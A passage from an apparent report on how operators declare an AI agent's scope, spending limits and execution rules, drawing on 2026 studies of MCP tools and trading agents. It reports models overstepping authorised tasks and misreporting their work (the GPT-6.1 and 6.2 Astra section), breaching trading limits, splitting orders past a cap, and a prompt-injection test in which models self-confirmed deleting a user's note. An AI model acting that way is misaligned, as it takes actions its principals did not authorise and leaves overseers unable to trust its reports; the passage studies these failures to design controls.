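Only 36% of the published tools act, while 51% read and 13% reason. But by February 2026, action tools' share of downloads had reached 65% overall, and it had risen from 21% to 71% for tools released by registered companies. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools for operating browsers and computers. General-purpose tools, which a list describes worst, make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools.

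The download shares are rough because Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a server with one price lookup tool and nine tools for managing orders therefore adds nine uses to the action total, even if the agent only looks up prices.

The number of public servers that can execute payments, as classified by a language model, rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The word "action" covers both these payments and an edit to a draft document, a very wide range for anyone trying to judge risk. Stein suggests future work could separate actions by how long their effects last, how much they matter and whether anyone can reverse them.

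### Declaring scope by tool, effect or exclusion

An operator can declare scope by naming the tools, by describing their effects, or by listing what the agent can't do. For the parts-buying agent, a declaration by tool might read, "The agent can use `get_price`, `place_order`, `cancel_order` and `send_email`." Software can generate this sentence from the agent's settings and later check that it's still accurate. But the sentence doesn't show whose orders the agent can cancel, because that depends on its credentials. A list of tools would also become almost useless if somebody added a browser, because an agent can take so many different actions with one.

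A declaration that describes actions by their effects covers what the agent can change, for whom, and whether anyone can undo it. For example, it might read: "The agent can order computer parts at the firm's expense, and the supplier will cancel an order free of charge until it ships. The agent can cancel any open order on the account, and the firm may not be able to reorder at the same price. The agent can send emails in the firm's name, and nobody can recall them." These statements hold whether the agent uses a dedicated tool or a browser. Tool annotations such as "read-only" and "destructive" give some of this information for individual tools.

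The Forum also recommends giving agents different authority over reversible and irreversible actions, with stricter limits on the irreversible ones. But whether an action is reversible can depend on timing and on other people. For example, an order may be free to cancel until it ships and impossible to cancel after that. A declaration that describes actions by their effects also tends to leave out reading, since an agent that opens the salary file changes nothing. Writing such a declaration takes judgement, and nobody could list all the effects an agent could have through a shell.

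A declaration by exclusion might read, "The agent can't open credit accounts, sign leases or cancel orders that staff placed." This is short and may be what a nervous owner most wants to know, but it covers only the dangers its writer thought of. A reader wouldn't learn from it that the agent can change the firm's delivery address. Exclusions are also hard to guarantee for an agent with a browser, because it may be able to reach a credit application in a few clicks.

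For most agents, the disclosure should probably state the effects of the agent's actions first, attach the tool list as supporting evidence, and list an action as excluded only if software blocks it. The Forum's profile similarly combines permitted, conditional and prohibited actions. The Forum presents the profile as an early contribution that will need revision, and reports no trial of whether it prevents mistakes.

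### Descriptions that do not match the code

An operator has to know a tool's effects to declare them, and usually learns them from the developer's description of the tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these descriptions are in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers. They counted a tool as inconsistent if its description claims more, less or something other than what the code does, is too vague to tell what the tool does, or omits an effect of running the tool.

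The DCIChecker detector collects each tool's description and code, including the project's own helper functions, down to three levels, and sensitive operations such as network requests. Without running the code, it asks a language model whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers disagree, even if only about the kind of mismatch, it prompts the model a third time to weigh the reasons for each answer.

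Asking twice matters because a model tends to favour the answer a question suggests. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, the first question alone caught only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. With the third prompt, the detector caught 97%, and only 4% of its alarms were false.

The detector found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of the 17,030 with a usable description. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 35% of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description, perhaps because some developers didn't realise that the software kit takes the description from comments in the code.

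The true rate may be somewhat higher. The detector had flagged half of the 400 hand-labelled tools and passed the other half. Eight of the flagged tools were actually consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. If the same error rates hold for the whole dataset, about 13% of the tools with descriptions are inconsistent, although this estimate relies on only five missed cases. The 97% catch rate would also fall to roughly 83%, because consistent tools are far more common in the full dataset than in the sample.

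About three-quarters of the inconsistent tools had a mismatch in their main function. The most common kind, at 35% of all cases, was overclaiming, in which the description includes something the code doesn't do. Other tools did more than their descriptions stated or had descriptions as vague as "Process some data." Some did something else entirely, such as a tool whose description was about weather forecasts but which looked up exchange rates.

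The remaining quarter had undeclared side effects, such as using a lot of computing resources, changing stored files or settings, and sending data elsewhere. One tool was described as converting local PDF files, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. A firm that relied on that description to declare its agent's scope would wrongly tell clients that their documents stayed on the firm's own computers.

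A declaration of scope that claims more than the tool does is harmful when the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange required the user's explicit approval before execution, but its code submitted the order directly. An operator who read the description would have classified the tool as "conditional" in the Forum's scheme, although the condition didn't exist.

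About 8% of the servers (183) accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, so an operator would do better to check the servers an agent uses than to assume the average applies to them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues think many of the mismatches come from outdated or careless documentation rather than malice, which makes them easier to fix, though they are still just as misleading.

Even an accurate description may omit the limits that matter. Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, which they chose from a popularity ranking of GitHub projects. Of the tool descriptions, 65% stated only the tool's basic function, usually in one short sentence. Another 28% added constraints such as input requirements. Only 7% included security information, such as access restrictions or guidance against misuse. Developers wrote more about the individual input fields, but fewer than 2% of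 tools had security information there.

### Scope that exists only as an instruction

The firm could protect the owner's monitor by adding "Never cancel an order that you didn't place" to the prompt. That would be a soft limit, because the agent's credentials would still work for every order on the account.

The verb in a declaration can show how a limit is enforced. "Cannot cancel staff orders" would mean that software blocks the cancellation, "may not" that the operator's policy forbids it, and "has instructions not to" that the prompt is the only safeguard. The Forum advises operators to focus on controls they can observe and enforce at the system level, such as tool restrictions, especially for actions with serious consequences.

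Instructions can still be quite effective. Shi, Fu and colleagues built a system called SpellSmith, which adds security guidance to tool descriptions and has the model reconsider a tool call before making it. In tests with 792 malicious prompts, the attacks succeeded only 0.13% of the time. This is encouraging evidence for combining careful wording with a second check. However, the attacks came from outsiders trying to misuse a tool, and an agent might also exceed its scope to finish a job that its user wants done, as when the parts-buying agent cancels the monitor to make room for the drives.

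OpenAI had a problem of this second kind in September 2026. When it released GPT-6 Astra early that month, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In late September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the update tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

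Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the update had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Neither account gives a failure rate, so it isn't clear how often the model overstepped.

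The episode suggests that a newer model may follow the same instructions less reliably than the one it replaces. If the parts-buying firm moved its agent to a new model and kept the prompt, the tool list and the credentials, a declaration of what the software makes possible would still be true, but one that relied on the prompt would need new tests. A declaration that relies on the prompt should therefore name the model version, and the operator should review it when the model changes.

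OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI states in its safety overview, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. An operator who wants to know whether an agent stayed within its scope should therefore check its tool-call records as well as the agent's report.

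## How large an action can be

An agent can stay within its scope and still do a lot of damage by taking a permitted action too many times or on too large a scale. The parts-buying agent is allowed to order drives, so an order for six hundred is within its scope even though its owner wants only six. An operator therefore has to declare size limits as well as scope. There are several kinds of size limit, and each has gaps.

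| Kind of limit | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | $2,000 an order | How many orders the agent places |
| Per period | $10,000 a month | Whether it all goes on the first morning |
| Rate | 12 orders an hour | How large each order is |
| Open exposure | $4,000 in undelivered orders | The total over time |
| Total across agents | $10,000 a month for all the firm's agents together | Which agent spends it |

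Open exposure is the amount at stake at any moment. The supplier in the example allows two open orders, so at $2,000 each the firm never has more than $4,000 outstanding with that supplier. But every delivery makes room for another order. If the supplier delivered overnight and the firm had no monthly cap, the agent could spend $80,000 in 20 working days.

Trading agents often combine these limits. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. Its software caps each trade, the total of all open positions, and the total staked on any one event. The cap per event matters because several contracts on the same election can all lose money at once. The software also closes any position that has lost more than a set fraction of its cost and stops opening positions when the account's value has fallen too far below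 its peak.

The direction of an action can matter as much as its size. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), which is about cryptocurrency trading, gives extreme volatility as an example of when an agent may only reduce its positions. A limit that blocked every order would trap the agent in a position it should leave. Similarly, a purchasing agent that has reached its monthly cap should normally still be able to cancel an order.

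### What the limits allow in total

Suppose the firm sets only the $2,000 cap per order and the limit of 12 orders an hour. In an eight-hour day the agent can place up to 96 orders and spend up to $192,000, which is probably far more than an owner would guess from either number.

A monthly cap of $10,000 fixes this if the software adds each order to the running total immediately. But a firm might count an order only when the invoice arrives, or update its totals overnight. Call the monthly cap C, the number of orders an hour r, the dollar cap per order s, and the delay in hours L. When the agent places its last order, the orders already counted come to no more than C. The uncounted orders all date from the past L hours, so there are at most r·L of them, each for at most s dollars. The most the agent can spend is therefore

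C + r·L·s = $10,000 + (12 × 8 × $2,000) = $202,000

for a delay of eight hours. With a delay of one hour, the bound is $34,000. Halving the monthly cap would lower the eight-hour figure by only $5,000, while halving the delay would lower it by $96,000. An operator who declares the cap without the delay has left out the more important number.

Using several agents also multiplies the total. Ten agents with separate $10,000 monthly caps and no delay can spend $100,000 between them, while under one shared $10,000 cap they can spend $10,000. A shared cap needs a shared count, and agents can still exceed the cap if they check that count at the same moment. If the month's total is $8,000 when all ten check it, each finds room for a $2,000 order and the total reaches $28,000. The software can prevent this by reserving the money before it sends each order.

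Counting an order as soon as the agent submits it removes the delay but makes cancellations harder to handle. If the software restores the $2,000 when the agent asks to cancel, but the supplier has already shipped, the agent can spend the same $2,000 twice. Restoring the money only after the supplier confirms the cancellation would be safer.

The period needs a definition too. Under a cap of $10,000 per calendar month, the agent can spend $10,000 on 31 January and another $10,000 the next day. A cap on any 30 consecutive days prevents this, but then the owner can't count on having the full budget again on the first of the month.

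A usable declaration might read: "The purchasing software rejects any order above $2,000, including tax and delivery. It also rejects any order that would bring the combined total for all our agents above $10,000 in any 30-day period. An order counts toward that total when an agent submits it." This is longer than "$10,000 a month", but it lets a reader work out how much the firm could lose.

### When the unit misleads

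The words "including tax and delivery" are there because a limit works only if it defines what it counts. Suppose the agent signs up for a backup service at $150 a month with a two-year minimum term. Software that checks only the first payment would record $150, although the firm has committed itself to $3,600. Similarly, a cap of 40 items would allow 800 drives if the supplier's catalogue counts a carton of 20 as one item.

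Options are a more extreme case. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares, usually 100 per contract, at a fixed price. The seller receives a fee and must supply the shares if the buyer uses that right. A seller who doesn't own the shares has sold an uncovered call and may have to buy them at whatever they cost by then.

Suppose an agent sells one uncovered call for $200, which obliges its principal to sell the buyer 100 shares at $50 each if the buyer chooses. If the share price rises to $80, the principal must buy the shares for $8,000 and sell them for $5,000, losing $2,800 after counting the $200 received. At $150 a share, the loss is $9,800. The share price has no upper limit, so the loss has none either, even though the agent sold only one contract and stayed well within a cap of, for example, five.

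The buyer of the same contract can lose at most $200, so a cap on the number of contracts sets the same limit for two very different risks. A cap on spending is even less suitable here, because selling the call brings money in. An operator could instead cap the loss under a stated price move, or have software block uncovered calls. The block is easier to explain to a principal and doesn't require estimating how far prices might move.

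### Whether agents keep to their limits

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models follow soft limits. Five language models traded cryptocurrencies and US shares for about 30 days in April and May 2026, at real prices but with pretend money. Every four hours, each model could gather information and trade. In one version, the models received a list of trading rules, some hard constraints and others only preferences, and a program checked their decisions against the rules.

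Pass rates on the hard constraints ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max most notably broke a limit on how much of the account could be in a single asset. This limit is labeled "hard" in the benchmark, but it was soft in the sense used here because the models could exceed it.

The models often had the right rule but miscalculated when combining their existing holdings with the new order and changes in price. Suppose an agent may hold at most 30% of a $10,000 account in one stock and already holds $2,500 of it. The stock rises by 10%, so the holding is now worth $2,750 and the account $10,250. The agent then buys another $400 of the stock. If it adds that to the old value, it gets $2,900, which is below the old limit of $3,000. The holding is actually worth $3,150, which is above the new limit of $3,075.

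A purchasing agent should get its remaining allowance from the accounting system rather than add up its past orders itself, because software does this kind of sum well.

An owner who looked only at returns wouldn't have noticed the breaches either. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both made a little under 6%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 88% of the hard-rule checks and GPT-5.4 only 68%. Newer models may well do better than these five.

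For this reason, several designs for trading agents do not let the model control its own limits. *Beyond Forecasting* puts its checks outside the prompt because earlier research found risk guidance in prompts unreliable. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, also calls for limits that the model cannot bypass, and warns that the checks must not delay orders too much.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured what such checks prevent and their downsides. The study ran 1,680 sessions on a simulated exchange with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute for 12 simulated minutes, the model received the current state of the market, its own open orders and the reason for any rejection, then sent new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (a lot is a standard trading quantity) cheaply or to act as a market maker.

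In some sessions, the only check was a limit on the account's worst-case position. In others, software rejected any order larger than about 20 lots, any order that would give the account bids or offers at more than two prices, and any order that would trade against one of the account's own orders. The strictest setting also limited the account's unfilled orders on each side of the market to a total of about 20 lots.

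The total cap seldom affected Sonnet. Of the 89 orders that the software rejected under the strictest setting, only 9 exceeded this cap, while 63 broke the rule on price levels. Sonnet's completed two-way trade fell by about 15%, mostly because of the other restrictions.

Without the checks, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, or in 2 of 30 when its prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. With the checks it never did, because the software rejects such orders. Similarly, if the parts-buying firm announces that its agent has never spent more than $2,000 on an order, and its software blocks larger orders, the record is evidence about the software. It is almost no evidence of how the agent would behave with a browser and a saved password.

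The study is therefore better evidence about controls than about obedience, since it didn't test whether a model keeps to a budget its principal has stated. It does show how a limit's period can affect how much it reduces trading. One rule blocked new orders from an account that had cancelled more than 90% of its orders from the past 30 minutes. With this rule and the size caps in place, a scripted market maker that placed large orders lost about 14% of its trading volume in 12-minute sessions but 75% in hour-long ones. There were only ten runs of each length, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a short trial is a poor guide to how much a limit will reduce trading.

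### Splitting one action into several

Publishing a threshold may lead people or agents to split an action into pieces that stay below it. Suppose the owner wants 40 drives at $140 each, and the software rejects the $5,600 order because it is above the $2,000 limit. The agent can then place two orders of 14 drives for $1,960 each and one of 12 for $1,680, all of which pass. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because after reading "order exceeds limit" it may treat smaller orders as the obvious way to finish the job. A supplier who knows the threshold could also help split the order by sending three quotes.

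Keeping the threshold secret wouldn't prevent this, because the agent can find it fairly precisely by seeing which of a few trial orders are rejected.

The usual reply is that a cumulative limit makes it pointless to split a large action into smaller ones, and one TradeGauntlet experiment supports this. Nandi and colleagues wrote a script that places six orders of 10 lots at one price, trades a little on the other side of the market, and cancels what remains. Displaying 60 lots can push the price in the script's favour even though it is designed to cancel most of them. Over 40 simulated runs, the script's average gain was exactly the same with a limit on single orders as with no limit. When the software also capped the total, the script lost money on average.

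That result depended on an assumption about how prices react to large displayed orders. When the reactions were fitted to real stock data, the cap removed only part of the benefit, and automated searches found split orders that got past the study's conduct rules. Lowering the cap can also hinder legitimate trading. A cap of about 20 lots hardly affected a script that was buying steadily for a legitimate purpose, but at about 10 lots the script completed 20 percentage points less of its order and the large market maker could hardly trade at all.

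A cumulative limit also has to add up the right things. In the example, the firm's monthly cap of $10,000 doesn't stop the three orders for drives, because together they cost only $5,600. If the firm set the $2,000 limit so that the owner would look at every large purchase, splitting the purchase avoided that review. A limit of $2,000 per supplier per day would catch the three orders, unless the agent spread them over three days or three suppliers. A limit on all orders for the same job would be better, but someone has to decide which orders belong together. The cap per event in *Beyond Forecasting* relies on the same kind of grouping, which is easier there because each contract names its event.

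So the objection is a good reason not to rely on a per-order limit, but a much weaker reason not to declare one. Whether a counterparty should see the limit is a separate question, because a spending cap can also reveal how much the buyer is willing to pay.

### Limits that shrink

The limits described so far stay the same until someone edits them. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes limits that fall when the evidence for trusting the agent no longer applies. The principal sets a ceiling that the agent's current authority can never exceed.

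The proposal separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. Suppose an agent traded well when tested in calm markets, and then the market is severely disrupted. The test results are still true, but they don't support letting the agent trade on its own now. The system finds which claims about the agent depended on calm conditions, withdraws them, and uses the firm's policy to determine how much authority the agent keeps. The agent might then have to trade with smaller limits, get a person's approval, or only make recommendations. It can regain authority when suitable evidence is available again.

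A profile for each field of work, such as trading, lists the kinds of action that the system governs. The system denies any consequential action that the agent's current authority does not explicitly permit. Actions that only gather information are not automatically allowed either, because they can disclose something or use up resources. Permissions, size limits, autonomy and approvals are separate parts of the agent's authority, so one can shrink while the others stay the same. If the parts-buying firm's price feed failed, for example, its agent might keep the right to search catalogues while its limit per order fell from $2,000 to $500.

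Some changes expand what an agent can do in one way and restrict it in another. If the firm raised the limit to $3,000 but required the owner to approve every order, the agent could buy more expensive things but could no longer buy anything on its own. A declaration that gave only the dollar figure would make this look like a simple increase.

Shajari tested the idea with a prototype connected to a simulated broker. Authority shrank and recovered as the rules specified, and the software rejected orders that relied on outdated authority. These scenario tests show that the mechanism can work in one setting, but not that it would reduce losses. The mechanism also depends on the system detecting that conditions have changed, which may be the hardest part in practice.

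A declaration is harder to keep accurate when the agent's limits change. The operator would need to state the ceiling, the current limit and when that limit last changed. The agent's own software can also apply an outdated limit. Shajari cites a case from the security organisation OWASP in which a purchasing agent gets authorisation for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the purchase goes ahead under the old authorisation. His system numbers each version of the agent's authority to prevent this. If the agent gets approval for an order under version 41 and its limit falls before the order leaves the queue, the software rejects the order because version 42 is now in force.

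## What happens between a decision and its effect

An order can be within the agent's scope and size limits and still go wrong on its way to the supplier. An order for six drives at $140 each might arrive by Friday, arrive twice, be charged at $155 each, or never ship because nobody read the approval request. Execution rules determine which happens. They are easy to leave out of a declaration because the software usually runs without errors even if nobody states them, as it did with the undisclosed order types at Direct Edge and UBS.

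The rules below are in the order in which they affect an action.

| Execution rule | What it fixes | A possible rule for the parts-buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | How an intention becomes a concrete action | "Keep ten drives in stock" counts drives already on order |
| Timing | When the action takes effect and when it lapses | An order lapses if nobody approves it by 5 p.m. |
| Price | The price or terms the agent may accept | The quoted price plus at most 3% |
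| Approval | Who must agree, and what happens if they don't answer | The owner approves orders above $500; silence means no |
| Incomplete results | What follows a partial delivery, timeout or error | The agent checks an order's status before trying again |
| Cancellation | Whether anyone can stop or undo the action, and until when | Free until the supplier ships |
| Precedence | Which instruction prevails when two conflict | The owner's instruction beats the office manager's |

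### From an intention to an order

"Hold 10% in X" is an intention rather than an order, because it doesn't specify a quantity, price or time. Suppose an agent manages $100,000 in cash and decides on Monday evening, after shares in X have closed at $50, to hold 10% of the account in X. A simple simulation would record a purchase of 200 shares at $50, for $10,000, even though nobody can trade at Monday's closing price once the market has closed. On Tuesday morning, sellers offer 120 shares at $51.00 and plenty more at $51.20. At least three orders would fit the agent's decision.

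| Order on Tuesday morning | Shares bought | Cost | Share of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 200 at the best prices available | 200 | $10,216 | 10.2% |
| Buy up to 200 at $51.00 or less now, and cancel the rest | 120 | $6,120 | 6.1% |
| Buy 200 at $50.50 or less by the end of the day, if the price never falls that far | 0 | $0 | 0% |

The simulation omits the overnight delay, the extra $216 and the possibility that the order fails. "Hold" also does not specify whether the agent should sell some shares when a price rise takes the position above 10%. An operator should therefore declare the intention and the execution separately.

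Purchasing has the same gap. If the owner asks the agent to keep ten drives in stock and the shelf holds four, the agent orders six on Monday. The shelf still holds four on Tuesday, so an agent that ignores open orders will order six more. Only the supplier's cap of two open orders would stop it from ordering again on Wednesday.

*Agentic Trading* uses the term "implicit execution" for the assumption that an agent trades at the closing price, with no delay or constraint. To prevent it, the survey proposes an action contract, which is a fixed format for the step from decision to order. The contract takes a decision, such as a target share of the portfolio, and turns it into orders with typed fields for side, size, limit price and time in force, plus a method for placing them, such as "submit immediately" or "spread over five minutes". It also covers rejections, partial fills and timeouts,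 and returns them to the agent's memory so that the agent doesn't plan around shares it never bought.

Of the survey's seven methodological recommendations for researchers, MR-3 covers action semantics, meaning what an agent's output stands for, and MR-4 covers execution and costs. A reader needs information on both to compare two trading results. An agent that appears to earn 6% by trading at the close without fees may be worse than one that earns 4% after delays and fees.

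Many papers don't report execution semantics. Of the 80 closed-loop studies in the survey, 47 (59%) do. The researchers counted missing or unclear information as unreported. They identified 246 candidate records, kept 185, and then selected the 80 studies whose systems produce tradable actions and test them in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading.

The researchers coded 61 of the 80 studies in a single pass, using only abstracts and selected passages. An earlier check found complete agreement between coders, but it covered only 15 papers, seven of which the current criteria would exclude. A paper can count as reporting its execution semantics if it states that its system produces only target weights, so the 47 papers counted do not all describe realistic execution. The count covers only research papers, so it isn't evidence about how many commercial trading agents have clear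 execution rules or how many vendors disclose them to clients.

### Timing and price

A delay can change the effect of a decision. *Agentic Trading* notes that an agent can act only on market data it has already received, and that an order may be worthless if the agent takes longer to decide than the opportunity lasts.

When an agent makes purchases, waiting for approval can add hours between its decision and the order. Say the agent finds six drives at $140 each in the morning and asks the owner to approve an $840 order. The owner approves it at four o'clock, when the price has risen to $155. The order now costs $930, which passes the size check because it is far below the $2,000 limit, but the owner agreed to $840. With a 3% tolerance, the software would reject any price above $144.20 and ask again. The declaration should state how long an approval lasts and which price it covers.

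### Tool annotations and their defaults

The *Tools* specification from Model Context Protocol (MCP) states that there "should" always be a person who can deny a tool call, and that applications "should" show confirmation prompts. These are recommendations, so an application can follow the standard without ever asking anyone. Tool annotations can help the application decide when to ask. MCP's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, defines them, and a post from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives examples of what a client could do with each.

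| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things, for example delete them | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
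| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities, such as websites | True | Treat the output with suspicion |

A client that follows the cautious defaults will assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

All four annotations are hints, and the server's developer can get them wrong or lie. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise let each client decide how much weight to give the hints but required it to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The July 2026 specification keeps this requirement, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations.

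A false "read-only" label is riskier than a false "destructive" label, which leads to an unnecessary prompt for the user. A client that relies on a false "read-only" label may skip the prompt before a tool deletes the firm's records.

Even an honest annotation can mislead a buyer. The definition of "destructive" contrasts destructive changes with purely additive ones, and placing an order arguably only adds something. A careful developer could therefore mark `place_order` as non-destructive, although each call spends the firm's money. An operator shouldn't assume that a tool declared non-destructive is harmless.

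Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, measured how developers use the annotations. On 27 July 2026 they took a snapshot of the official MCP registry and requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. They received listings for 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers and didn't call any of the tools. They didn't cover servers that run only on a user's own computer.

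One publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 45% of the tools, and all of them had all four annotations. The overall figures look very different without Pipeworx.

| | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Destructive and not read-only | 3.1% | 3.2% |

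Each of the four annotations can be true, false or missing, which gives 81 possible patterns. The three most common patterns covered 75.8% of all tools. A template can fill in the same values for every tool a publisher releases, so the presence of an annotation is poor evidence that anyone considered that particular tool. The repetition doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since many tools do similar things. Over half of the tools were marked read-only but also had a value for `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning for read-only tools.

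An operator who generates a declaration from annotations may just be copying somebody's template. The few tools that spend money or delete things are worth checking by hand.

### Whether anyone asks a person first

Annotations help only if some component acts on them. The host application can prompt the user for a decision before it forwards a call. The server can also prompt the user, through a feature called elicitation, but only if the host relays the prompt. The server can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user.

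*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of both sides. It counted a tool as destructive if the tool could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than MCP's and would cover a payment.

The server sample consisted of 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible code repositories in the official registry: the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program flagged tools that might be destructive. Two language models independently coded 366 of these, and a third resolved disagreements. The models judged 269 to be destructive. Two people also coded 60 of the tools, and their category for how the tool confirms an action matched the models' for 58.

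The flagging program missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full, so they used those repositories to correct their estimates.

| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| No confirmation and no destructive annotation | 70% |
| A destructive annotation only | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
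| Asks a person if the host allows it, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person approves | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the top two rows is much less certain.

When a model can confirm its own action, it usually does so by setting a field such as `confirm=true`. This may prevent a slip, but it doesn't involve a person. The researchers tested such a field with a tool that returned a list of the user's notes containing a hidden instruction to delete an extra note. In runs where the hidden text didn't mention the field, the models tried to delete the extra note 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the field themselves. All five models were low-cost, and one never tried to delete the extra note, so the rate for stronger models could be very different.

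Servers that request a person's confirmation often don't require it. In the sample, 168 tools request confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the request, 30 of them go ahead anyway, 100 accept confirmation from the model instead, and 38 refuse.

Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source projects as hosts, including 25 applications and 16 kits for building agents. AI coding agents traced what happens to an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent repeated this for 20 hosts and agreed every time. Seven hosts ask the user before ordinary calls, one decides from annotations, and one leaves the decision to a language model. The other 32, including all 16 kits, have no approval step by default.

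The researchers then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each application. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the action would run without enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they coded from documentation, lowered this to 47.5%. The result depends heavily on which applications they included. It also doesn't measure the share of real calls that nobody approves, because some pairs are far more common than others and users can change their settings. The study didn't test whether people read the prompts.

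The two sides seem to rely on each other to ask for confirmation. The developers of one server for the mapping program QGIS turned off the server's own confirmation by default because they expected clients to ask. Many of the kits' developers leave approval to whoever builds an application with the kits.

Prompting the user about every tool without a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label would cut the share of unapproved pairs from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also see prompts for 82.6% of pairs with harmless tools that the program had flagged, up from 32.5%, and they may stop reading prompts that appear so often. If every host instead passed on the servers' questions, the share of unapproved pairs would fall only to 56.7%, because most servers never send any.

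Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts declare whether they obtain human approval. A server could then refuse to act only when nothing else would request approval. In the parts-buying firm, the operator's declaration should name the component that requests approval, the actions that require it, and what happens when nobody is available to give it. "A person approves all large orders" doesn't specify any of these.

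### Partial results, timeouts and retries

If the supplier ships four of the six drives, the agent can wait for the other two, order them elsewhere or treat the job as finished. If it orders two elsewhere and the supplier then ships the rest, the firm ends up with eight. Traders avoid this by deciding in advance how to handle a partly filled order, for example with a fill-or-kill order, and the purchasing agent needs an equivalent rule.

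Timeouts are harder because nobody at the firm knows whether the action went through. The agent calls `pay_invoice` to pay $840 for the drives. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the software records a timeout. The agent tries again and the second payment also goes through, so the firm has paid $1,680 for $840 worth of drives. Both calls worked correctly, and each was below the $2,000 limit.

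Trofimov and Novikov analyse this case by separating what happened from what the agent's software has observed. While the outcome is unknown, retrying may pay the invoice twice. Treating the payment as complete may leave the supplier unpaid. Requesting a refund may return money that the firm never sent. Waiting avoids all three mistakes but doesn't settle the invoice.

The retry would be safe if the payment tool were idempotent, meaning that a repeated call had no further effect. Some tools are naturally idempotent. Setting the delivery address to 12 Mill Road twice has the same result as setting it once. A payment tool needs a way to detect repeats. Usually, the client sends the same identifier, called an idempotency key, with every attempt at a given payment. When the server receives a key it has already processed, it returns the original result without paying again.

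The client has to create one key for each intended payment and reuse it on every retry. MCP's request identifier can't serve as this key, because *Key Changes* says that under the July 2026 revision, a client that loses its connection during a call must resend the call with a new identifier. Comparing the arguments isn't enough either, because the firm may want another six identical drives a week later. The server also has to remember keys long enough to recognize a late retry. Cboe checks order identifiers only against live orders, so this check would miss a duplicate sent after the original order is no longer live.

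An `idempotentHint` marks a call as safe to retry but doesn't provide a key. Trofimov and Novikov note that a tool that accepts a key can show this only in its input schema. They argue that unless the tool can safely repeat a call or report what happened to the first one, no retry procedure can both resolve the call and rule out every mistake. They derive this from their definitions and leave the formal proof for later work. An optional MCP extension gives clients a handle for checking on a long-running call, but the client can lose that handle in the same dropped connection.

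A client can also repeat a call when nothing has failed. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that when an MCP server pauses for confirmation, the client's repeated call is a retry. A server that reserved six drives before asking could reserve six more when the answer arrives.

A useful declaration for the payment tool might read: "Repeating a payment with the same key within 30 days has no effect. After a timeout, the agent checks the payment's status and retries only with the original key. If it can't find out what happened within an hour, it stops and asks the owner."

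### Cancelling and reversing

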